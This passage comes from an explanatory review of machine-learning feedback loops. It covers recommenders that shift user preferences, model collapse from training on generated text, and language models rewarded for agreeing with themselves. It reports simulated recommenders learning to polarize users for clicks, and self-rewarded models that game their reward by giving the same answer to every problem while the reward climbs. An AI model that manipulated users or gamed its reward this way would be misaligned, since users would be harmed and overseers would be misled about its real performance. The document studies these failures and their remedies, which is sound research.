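
Training then ignores every loss $\ell$ below the threshold and gives large losses extra weight. With a threshold of 1 on the news site, the even mix is the only one that leaves nobody's loss above the threshold, so the method finds that mix without data on who likes politics. But corrupted or deliberately misleading records also produce large losses, so they get extra weight too.

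The researchers tested the method on a system that suggests the next word as people type. They asked 1,000 paid online workers to copy tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, rate the system and say whether they would go on using it. They used the answers to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. For African-American English, the smaller group in the simulation, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the other group. However, the workers were copying assigned tweets, and no one actually left a service.

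### Do click-maximizing systems make people predictable?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the way for an algorithm to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he blames such algorithms for a revival of fascism.

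A platform benefits when readers have strong preferences that it knows about. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a person who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. If a reader clicks on half of all sport stories and half of all politics stories, a recommender will get about 50 clicks from 100 stories, whichever it shows. If the reader comes to click on 90% of sport stories and 10% of politics stories, a recommender that shows only sport will get about 90.

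*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so a system might gain very little from it compared with showing them what they already like. The post adds that someone who discovers a new channel and then watches all its videos has become more predictable, but may have only learned about the channel rather than developed a new preference.

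A system trained only to predict the next click gets no reward for changing the user. It may still do so by accident, as the ordinary oracle did in Jiang's simulation. Reinforcement learning can reward such changes if the goal is to maximize clicks over a long period. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommenders didn't use reinforcement learning, but those in two later simulations did.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, initially mostly near 130 degrees. The users gradually adopted preferences that the available content would satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there.

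| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the chosen content by the users' original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender concentrated users' preferences in one region. It got the most engagement, but the content was worth about nothing by its users' original preferences. The short-term recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. The penalty in the last row compares each user's preferences with their original ones and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate users would lead to manipulation under reinforcement learning, and that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs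 in practice.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, had a Q-learning recommender show each simulated user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own. One user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one meant 0.3 fewer expected clicks. With 20 recommendations left, the recommender would still gain clicks overall if the right-wing article raised the user's click rate on left-wing articles by more than 1.5 percentage points.

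The recommender learned to do this. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposite side, and the rest showing articles from the user's own side. It didn't use this polarizing strategy on the centrist user, on whom it had no effect. A crude alternative recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards, so the manipulation gained little even in a setting designed to allow it.

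These simulations support Russell's reasoning about incentives. They can't show that real platforms change people this way, because the researchers decided in advance how their simulated users would react.

### What happens on real platforms

A large experiment at Netflix found that improving the recommender made viewing as a whole less concentrated. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied about 8.6 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the period. The improvements increased total viewing and made people rely more on recommendations. They also shifted viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, but made little difference to niche titles.

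Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, explain this with a model in which a recommender with too little data on a person's taste recommends a hit by default. A better algorithm can predict from limited data that someone would prefer a less famous film, but it still can't do much for niche titles, which have too few viewers to learn from.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They fitted a model of viewers' choices to data on two million American Netflix subscribers and estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender.

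| Replacement | Change in engagement | Variety of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, as Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% | Much lower |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | Much lower |
| Random titles | −16% | Hardly any higher |

If the current system greatly reduced the overall variety of viewing, random recommendations should raise it noticeably. These estimates come from a model, although its predictions about how viewers switch between titles agreed fairly well with a randomized experiment. They also don't include the effects of years of retraining.

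Both Netflix papers are about which titles a whole population watches, and the population's viewing can stay varied while each person's narrows. Suppose ten people each divide their time equally among the same ten genres, and a recommender then shows each person only one genre, different for each. The entropy of each person's viewing falls from 3.3 bits to 0, but total viewing is still spread evenly over the ten genres.

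Audits that follow individual accounts more often find narrowing. *PersonaAct* (2026) used software agents that imitated real viewers on Chinese short-video platforms. On Bilibili, the videos shown to new accounts became less diverse as the agents kept watching, and the entropy of the video categories fell. Some of this narrowing happens with any recommender that starts with no information about a user and gradually learns what they like. Established recommendations were also harder to escape on some platforms than on others. For one of the two simulated viewers, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, scored 0.11 on a measure of how easily a user can escape, compared with 0.27 for Bilibili. For the other, the scores were closer, at 0.29 and 0.34.

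Such results may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings quickly went out of date. It also notes that automated accounts often behave differently from real people. Several of the earlier studies had found a strong tendency towards narrow recommendations, which users could reverse by deliberately switching to other content.

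*Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a small live trial in which people clicked on 65.4% of ordinary personalized recommendations and 62.1% of those from a version that added diversity. The click rate for ordinary recommendations stayed between 65% and 67% for 53 days. It would probably have risen if the system had been making its users' clicks much more certain. But the trial was short, its users could adjust the recommender, and a steady average could hide changes in individuals.

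Older evidence is just as divided. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which both the films recommended to users and the films they watched became less diverse over time. They also cite a study of Facebook in which people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did, and several studies of online news that found evidence against the effect. None of these field studies showed that a recommender's predictions became more accurate because its users had become less varied.

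### Narrower viewing and changed tastes

A person's taste may stay the same even when their viewing narrows. The successful attempts to reverse narrow recommendations on TikTok fit this explanation, although many involved automated accounts. A better test would give real users a broad selection again after months of narrow recommendations. If they went back to their old variety of choices, the recommender had probably limited what they saw without changing their taste.

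Choices can also narrow when people let software choose for them. In an experiment with films, books and podcasts, *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that using AI agents based on language models made people's selections less distinctive and less diverse. This can happen even if people's preferences stay the same, because the agent makes the selection.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, raise a more basic problem. Platforms infer people's preferences from their behavior, yet many people seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. A rise in clicks on angry political posts could therefore mean that users have come to like them, or only that they find them hard to ignore.

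A randomized experiment on Twitter supports the distinction. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards their political opponents, but users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, because giving people what they ask for can narrow their feeds.

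## Generative models trained on generated data

Unlike clicks, loans and arrests, which come from people even when a model has influenced them, text and images can come entirely from a model. Training on such data can damage models over several generations, an effect researchers call "model collapse". *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, when models lose rare cases, from a late stage, when they have often lost most of their variety.

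### How a finite sample loses rare words

Suppose 1% of the words in some human text are "heron", and each model copies the word frequencies in a sample of 100 words. The chance that the sample doesn't contain "heron" is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In that case, the model gives the word a probability of zero, so it can't appear in any later sample. If "heron" appears once, its frequency stays at 1% and the next sample has the same 37% chance of missing it. If it appears twice, its frequency rises to 2% and that chance falls to 13%.

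The chance that "heron" has disappeared is 53% after two generations, 73% after five and about 84% after ten. Its average frequency over many such chains of models stays at 1%, because it becomes more common in a few of them. But a word that has become more common can still disappear in a later sample, and a word that has disappeared can't return. Every chain therefore eventually ends with a single word, and there is a 1% chance that this word is "heron".

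Overall variety falls much more slowly. For a word with probability $p$, the average of $p(1-p)$ falls by 1% per generation when each sample contains 100 words, so it takes about 69 generations to halve.

The time until only one word remains grows in proportion to the sample size. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an estimate that there are about a quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text. They conclude that at this scale developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. Total collapse is the late stage, though, and rare words can disappear much earlier. In a sample of a million words, a word with a frequency of one in a million has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

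Real models don't copy frequencies exactly. Shumailov and colleagues list two further sources of error: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training method may favour some solutions over others. Because of these errors, a model can assign some probability to things that weren't in the sample. It might therefore bring back a lost word, but it might also produce nonsense that no human ever wrote.

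### The shrinking bell curve

The same loss occurs with measurements such as people's heights. Suppose someone fits a bell curve to a sample by calculating its mean and variance, draws a new sample of the same size from the curve, and repeats the process. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, even though each estimate is right on average.

This happens because the errors multiply. If one estimate is 20% too high and the next is 20% too low, the variance ends up at $1.2\times0.8=0.96$ times its original value. With samples of $n$ measurements, the logarithm of the variance falls by about $1/(n-1)$ per generation on average. The variance typically halves in about 68 generations if $n=100$ and in about six if $n=10$.

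The theorem also shows that the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean, which shifts by some sampling error in each generation. Its expected squared drift increases by $\sigma^2/n$ per generation, where $\sigma^2$ is the original variance. Rare cases also disappear, but this doesn't cause the distance to grow.

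### An experiment with Wikipedia articles

To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 more, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used that model to generate another, and so on. They published examples up to the ninth generation and ran each experiment five times.

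Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When later models trained on generated text and none of the original training text, perplexity on human-written test articles rose from 20 to 28, or from 4.3 to 4.8 bits per token. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original, performance fell only slightly. In one example, the ninth model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had different-coloured tails.

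The researchers also used the first model to score the text that later models generated. More of this text had low perplexity in each generation, so most of it was becoming more predictable. But later models also generated a growing number of sequences that the first model would practically never have produced.

Error on generated text can therefore fall while error on human text rises. Suppose that one word follows a certain phrase 90% of the time in human writing, and a rarer word follows it 10% of the time. The table shows what happens as successive models give the rarer word less probability.

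| Model's probability for the rarer word | Average loss on its own text (bits) | Average loss on human text (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 0% | 0 | Infinite |

As with Khritankov's house prices, a test set drawn from the same altered data as the training set would show only the results in the middle column, and the models would seem to be improving.

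It is hard to tell how much of the damage in the Wikipedia experiment came from sampling. The researchers generated text with beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds. This removes unlikely text even when the model has learned the right probabilities. It also tends to produce repeated phrases, but when the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original. Schaeffer and colleagues add that in an earlier version of the experiment, the models eventually stopped getting worse, with perplexity levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

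### Keeping the old data

The Wikipedia experiment mostly discarded old data after each generation, but developers can keep their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two approaches by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one version, each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, while in the other, the researchers added them to all the earlier stories, including the originals.

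They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely tokens when it generates text. At a temperature of 1, tokens appear as often as the model's probabilities imply, while lower temperatures make likely tokens more common. The table shows perplexity, calculated from the reported losses on original stories.

| Model | Temperature | First model | Fourth, old data kept | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
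|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | not reported |

Perplexity fell slightly when the researchers kept the old data. Part of the advantage came from the dataset growing with every generation. But when they replaced the data with an equally large set of new stories, the fourth small GPT-2 model still had a perplexity of 8.8.

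The paper explains the difference with a chain of linear regressions, each trained on noisy outputs from earlier ones. If $c$ is the first model's error, the $n$th model's error is $cn$ when new data replace the old. When the data accumulate, the error is

$$c\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right),$$

which never exceeds about $1.64c$. The $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise has only $1/i$ of the effect on the model and $1/i^2$ of the effect on squared error.

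Variety can shrink even when average error is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of celebrities. When generated images replaced the earlier data, the generators ended up producing essentially one face. When generated images were added to the earlier data, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The generator could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them.

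### How much human text is enough

Hardt applies his work on retraining to language models that learn from a mixture of fresh human text and text from the current model. Human text has the same role here as item quality in his example of clicks. If the data is unlimited and 10% of it is human text, each retraining closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the model's word probabilities and those of human text, so seven rounds close just over half of the original gap.

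The gap can still close if the human share shrinks towards zero, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only $1/(t+1)$ of the gap remains after $t$ rounds. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. For the gap to close, the sum of the shares must grow without limit.

In Hardt's model, keeping old generated text slows the correction. If 10% of the text added each round is human and the initial dataset is as large as one round's additions, halving the gap takes about 1,500 rounds instead of seven. This is consistent with the results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who start with good data, so keeping it prevents new mistakes from taking over. Hardt starts with a model that is wrong, and the old data preserve its mistakes.

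Hardt's assumption of unlimited data also rules out the loss of rare words by chance. But a little human text also helps when samples are small. In the "heron" example, if each word in the sample had a 10% chance of coming from human text, a lost word would have about a 10% chance of returning in each generation. The average of $p(1-p)$ would settle at about 95% of its original value instead of falling to zero.

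Recent papers don't agree on the minimum share of human text needed to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews one theory that requires a non-negligible share of real data and another in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. The papers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to an increase without limit. In one experiment they discuss, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids it.

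*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model that avoids collapse in the stricter sense can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone if too much generated data accumulates. Whether a model collapses depends on the source of the generated data as well as its share. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In these networks, a model that learns only from generated data can remain stable if its teacher is anchored to a stable source, but it collapses if errors can reach it from a model without such an anchor.

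### Choosing the likeliest answer

Sampling changes the data by chance, in either direction, whereas a model that always gives the most likely answer changes it systematically. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) illustrates this with photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to show which are which. A model that always picks the most likely label calls every new photograph "nurse". If users add enough of these photographs to double the dataset, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead chooses "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at about 67%.

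A model that gives the most likely answer is right for 67% of the photographs, while one that labels them at random is right for only 56%. A developer who selects for accuracy will therefore prefer the first model, even though it distorts the next dataset.

Taori and Hashimoto's condition for stability is that labels appear in a model's output about as often as in its training data. They call this uniform faithfulness. Suppose each model changes a label's frequency by at most $\delta$, and a share $\lambda$ of new labels comes from the model. The first model adds an error of up to $\delta$, at most $\lambda\delta$ of which passes through the data to the next model, which can add another $\delta$. The total can never exceed

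$$\delta\,(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots)=\frac{\delta}{1-\lambda}.$$

If half of the new labels come from the model, the limit is $2\delta$, and if 80% do, it is $5\delta$. This assumes that $\delta$ doesn't increase as the dataset grows and that people's own labels keep the same frequencies over time.

The researchers tested this on image classifiers with data that accumulated over many rounds. In a dataset where half the pictures showed dogs, the classifiers nearly reproduced the label frequencies of their training data from the start. After 90 rounds with 80% of new labels coming from the model, the share of pictures they labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Their accuracy rose by 1.6 points because they had more data. These classifiers also chose the most likely label, but earlier research had found that classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly tend to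 reproduce its label frequencies where they are uncertain.

In a second task, models described who was doing what in a picture. For activities associated with women in the dataset, about 70% of the people were labelled "female", but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. With this initial error of 20 points, the formula gives no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the models predicted "female" 97% of the time when they supplied 80% of new labels, and 95% when they supplied half. At 97%, the entropy of the predicted label is 0.19 bits, compared with 0.88 bits at the original 70%. For activities associated with men, the predictions moved towards "male".

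Text generation showed the same difference between the two ways of answering. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences over 13 rounds, with 80% of new completions coming from the model. They compared beam search with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. They used the number of quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text, since human completions averaged only 0.1.

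| Method | Quotation marks, first model | Quotation marks, last model | Toxic completions, first model | Toxic completions, last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 | 14.5% | 11.5% |

Beam search made toxic text rarer because the first model already produced less of it than the dataset contained (23%). The feedback loop amplified that difference, which was desirable in this case.

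Training GPT-2 five times as long raised its memorisation rate from 11% to 25% and brought beam search close to the stability of sampling, with 0.8 quotation marks in the last round, but the text was less coherent. Sampling avoids the systematic push towards common answers, but it still loses rare ones by chance, and nucleus sampling chooses only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

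### When a group disappears from the data

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) examines what happens to minority groups when each new model learns from the previous one's outputs. In one set of experiments, a fixed generator supplied the images, and each classifier learned from labels assigned by its predecessor. Over 40 generations, accuracy on the original digit-recognition data fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. Yet when the researchers scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, as someone unaware of the loop might do, it appeared nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair.

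In another set of experiments, the generators also learned from one another. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the share of generated pictures showing the gender that the study treated as the minority eventually fell to 0%. The classifiers again looked far more accurate against their predecessors' labels than on the original data, where their accuracy was poor throughout. Error measured against those labels nearly vanished in experiments that also removed an entire group. These were trained models, but the loop was artificial, and its most severe form used only generated data.

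It was hard to predict which kind of variety would disappear. On one set of coloured digits, the generated pictures converged on something like an 8, which changed the balance between classes but hardly affected the balance between groups. Balancing a face dataset by race didn't prevent the loss of variety, because the first generator rarely produced faces from most of the racial groups.

Mixing in real pictures slowed the decline. Wyllie and colleagues also tried selecting training batches so that every combination of group and label appeared equally often. Applying this to the generators usually preserved more balance, but it couldn't restore people the generators rarely produced. In some cases, repeatedly selecting the same few minority examples also exposed them to more errors.

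### Generated text in real training data

Developers worried about this before chatbots became common. In their preprint, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) cite Google researchers who watermarked machine translations because they feared their system would later learn from its own output. Other developers use generated text deliberately. TinyStories, the "real" data in Gerstgrasser's experiments, consists of stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

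Models now generate far more text than they used to, but other models train on only some of it. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that implies ChatGPT was producing about a thousandth as many words each day as all of humanity. Much of that text stays in private conversations. People also choose which outputs to publish, and developers filter what they collect. This selection might remove errors or make the text more uniform, but neither Taori and Hashimoto nor Gerstgrasser and colleagues included it in their experiments.

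None of the studies discussed here measured the share of generated text in a deployed model's training data, or tracked how the variety of its output changed between versions. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that large developers will avoid a catastrophic rise in error because they keep their old data, add new human text and improve their filters. They also expect models to lose some rare kinds of data, but say it is unclear how much or how fast. They consider declining diversity in generated text a more immediate concern, and cite several studies of it. But a language model's answers can become less varied for other reasons, such as training on human ratings or on the model's own votes. To attribute a loss of variety to generated text, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in how much generated text they trained on.

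## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Some newer training methods directly reward a language model for giving the same answer each time it attempts a question, whereas training on generated text removes rare cases largely by chance. Researchers use these methods to improve mathematical reasoning without paying anyone to supply correct answers. In several experiments, the model eventually gave the same answer to every question.

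Reinforcement learning for reasoning normally needs an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. With a majority-vote reward, the program instead treats the model's most common answer to each problem as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 32 times and answers "12" in 20 of those attempts. If each attempt earns a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.625. If all 32 attempts had given the same answer, the average would have been 1, even if that answer was wrong. The model's error, measured against its own majority answers, can therefore fall to zero while it gets every problem wrong.

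### How the favourite answer takes over

Suppose a model answers a problem with four possible answers, giving one wrong answer 40% of the time and each of the other three, including the right one, 20% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5, and that the model makes enough attempts for its most common answer to win the vote. The probability of the 40% answer then rises to 50%, 60% and 69% over three rounds. Its lead grows every round, so it wins every later vote and its probability approaches 1. The table compares this with training on the correct answer.

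| Rounds | Right answer, majority vote | Entropy (bits) | Right answer, answer key | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.92 | 20% | 1.92 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.91 | 65% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.21 | 94% | 0.44 |

Entropy falls whether a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself or for matching an answer key, because rewarding one answer makes the others rarer. But with a key, the rewarded answer stays the same whatever the model prefers, so if the model favours a wrong answer, training has to reverse that preference before its answers can become nearly certain.

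*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The share of attempts that gave the most common answer rose much faster under majority voting than under training with correct answers. Once this share reached its limit, accuracy levelled off too, at around step 125.

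The calculation explains why a model's answer to each problem becomes certain, but not why it would give the same answer to different problems. A model that always answers "12" to one problem and "7" to another also earns the full reward. Each answer can therefore become predictable while the dataset stays varied, just as the recommender made each user predictable while dividing the population. Whether a model goes on to give every problem the same answer depends on what is easiest for it to learn.

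### Early gains and a sudden collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the same model specialised in mathematics. At each step, the model attempted 16 problems, 32 times each. They ran separate experiments on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 from past competitions, and 17,398 mostly harder ones from the DAPO dataset. They then tested the model on three sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

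At its best, majority voting roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. On MATH and the past competitions, it did about as well as training with correct answers. On DAPO, accuracy rose just as quickly at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving the model. Accuracy also collapsed when training with majority voting on MATH continued for more than two passes through the data.

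The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with "1" and a few unrelated words or symbols. Its entire response to a question about perfect squares was "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. The words had become almost random, so a measure of variety in the text would not have shown the collapse in the answers.

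Shafayat and colleagues argue that the reward encourages this collapse, since identical answers always earn the maximum. They also trained the model on only 30 competition problems, and it settled on one answer to each of nearly all of them and stayed accurate. Training depends on differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so the model stops learning from a problem once its attempts all agree. In a large dataset, new problems keep producing disagreements, and giving the same answer to every problem removes them all. The researchers offer this explanation only as a conjecture, but it fits the faster collapse on harder problems, where a model rarely reaches agreement by finding the right answer.

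A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH. These experiments on trained models show variety and measured error falling together more clearly than any case discussed so far. But the models are small by current standards, and none was in public use.

### Correct working followed by a wrong answer

In April 2026 a second group reported a collapse in which the model's reasoning remained intact. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on 1,024 problems at a time. Majority voting briefly improved Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, but its performance collapsed after about 500 steps.

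The paper prints two of the model's responses from step 846. In one, the model correctly worked out that preparing a sugar solution with 100 grams of water required 68.4 grams of sugar. In the other, it correctly derived $\tau_0/k$ as the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction proportional to its speed. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both problems. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it earned the full reward.

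The vote counts only final answers, so it didn't reward the model for abandoning correct reasoning or for using the result. In this case, the model could evidently still solve the problems after the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar response, in which a model trained by majority vote correctly calculates 142 and then answers 0.

In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized for mathematics, did well under majority voting. According to the main text, it improved in both mathematics and science, but the appendix describes it as stable only in mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on science, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. Strong earlier training in a subject seems to help, but it doesn't always prevent collapse, since the model that answered "1" to everything was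 also specialized for mathematics.

### Rewards for confidence

Other methods reward a model for being sure of its next token. One such reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the response. Another is higher when those probabilities have lower entropy.

A model can earn these rewards by repeating itself, without settling on any answer, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Suppose a response has 300 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token. If the model adds 2,700 tokens of repetition with almost no entropy, the average drops to about 0.05 bits, even though the original 300 tokens are no more certain.

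Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of collapse. A model trained for low entropy repeated itself until it reached the length limit, whereas one trained with majority voting gave short responses. Majority voting removes variety from the final answers, while a confidence reward removes it from the text itself. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, models rewarded for self-certainty collapsed in every setting, including the mathematical model, which did so after about 200 steps.

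### Why wrong votes can still help

In one earlier experiment, majority voting raised the share of test problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right from 66.4% to 85.2%. The calculation in the table above doesn't account for this gain, because in it majority voting only strengthens the answer the model already gives most often and so never corrects a wrong one. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the gain by a fact the calculation omits: a model uses the same parameters for every problem. Each training step combines the adjustments from many problems, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it.

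The adjustments from correct labels partly share a direction, presumably towards better reasoning in general. Those from wrong labels mostly point in unrelated directions, because the model makes different mistakes on different problems. When the number of problems in a training step quadruples, the sum of adjustments that share a direction becomes four times as large, but the sum of unrelated adjustments only doubles. With enough problems, the effects of wrong labels therefore largely cancel out, even if many labels are wrong.

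Wilson and colleagues measured these adjustments in five Qwen and Llama models. On average, rewards based on majority voting moved each model in the same direction as rewards based on correct answers, within the margin of error. They then altered the rewards based on correct answers to see which kinds of mistake mattered. They scored the resulting direction on a scale where 1 means the same direction as with correct answers and 0 means an unrelated one. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29, and reversing about 30% by that rule pushed the model away from the right direction.

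This may also explain the collapse, because answering "1" to everything is the same mistake on every problem, so the pushes towards it would add up instead of cancelling. Wilson and colleagues predict that voting will fail where mistakes are shared, but they followed training for only about 20 steps, and the collapse on DAPO came after hundreds. Self-certainty, which favours confident responses to every problem, scored about 0.90 on their scale, so its errors don't fully cancel even at the start.

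The two rewards led to different results even in those 20 steps. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems and tested each version on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| Change in accuracy on MATH-500 (percentage points) | Majority vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | +23.7 | +26.2 |
| Majority of 64 attempts | +2.6 | +9.9 |

Both rewards improved the accuracy of single attempts far more than that of majority answers. Much of what the model learned was to give its most common answer more often. Training with correct answers makes a model's responses less varied in the same way. Voting also corrected some wrong majority answers. Of the 66 hardest test problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after training, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

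But majority voting showed early signs of trouble. The gap between the average reward and the model's true accuracy on its training problems grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while it barely changed when the model trained on correct answers. Mistakes from different steps also tended slightly in the same direction, so they accumulated a little faster than independent errors would. Doubling the number of problems per step didn't eliminate the difference between the two methods.

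### Stopping early and choosing easier problems

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to see when accuracy peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so a small set of verified answers was enough to choose a good stopping point.

They also suggest using some verified answers in training itself, but they didn't test this. A small share might not be enough to keep a model from giving every problem the same answer. Suppose a model's attempts match its majority answer 80% of the time and are correct 70% of the time. If 10% of the problems have verified answers, its average reward is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.7=0.79$. A model that always answers "1" would earn about 0.90, even if it got every verified problem wrong. Trying to solve the problems would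 earn a higher reward only if more than about 22% of them had verified answers, though a smaller share might still make the constant answer harder to discover.

Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through those problems. The model became about as accurate as one trained with correct answers on the whole dataset. The researchers could choose the easy problems without an answer key by picking those on which the original model agreed with itself most often. The reward soon levelled off at around 0.9, so the model had little to gain from giving the same answer to every problem. The researchers warn that collapse could still happen with longer training.

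Preparing the model beforehand can also help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems before using majority votes to reward it. The model then improved substantially if the solutions included detailed reasoning, but not if they omitted it. Training it first on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the improvement larger.

### Taking labels from somewhere else

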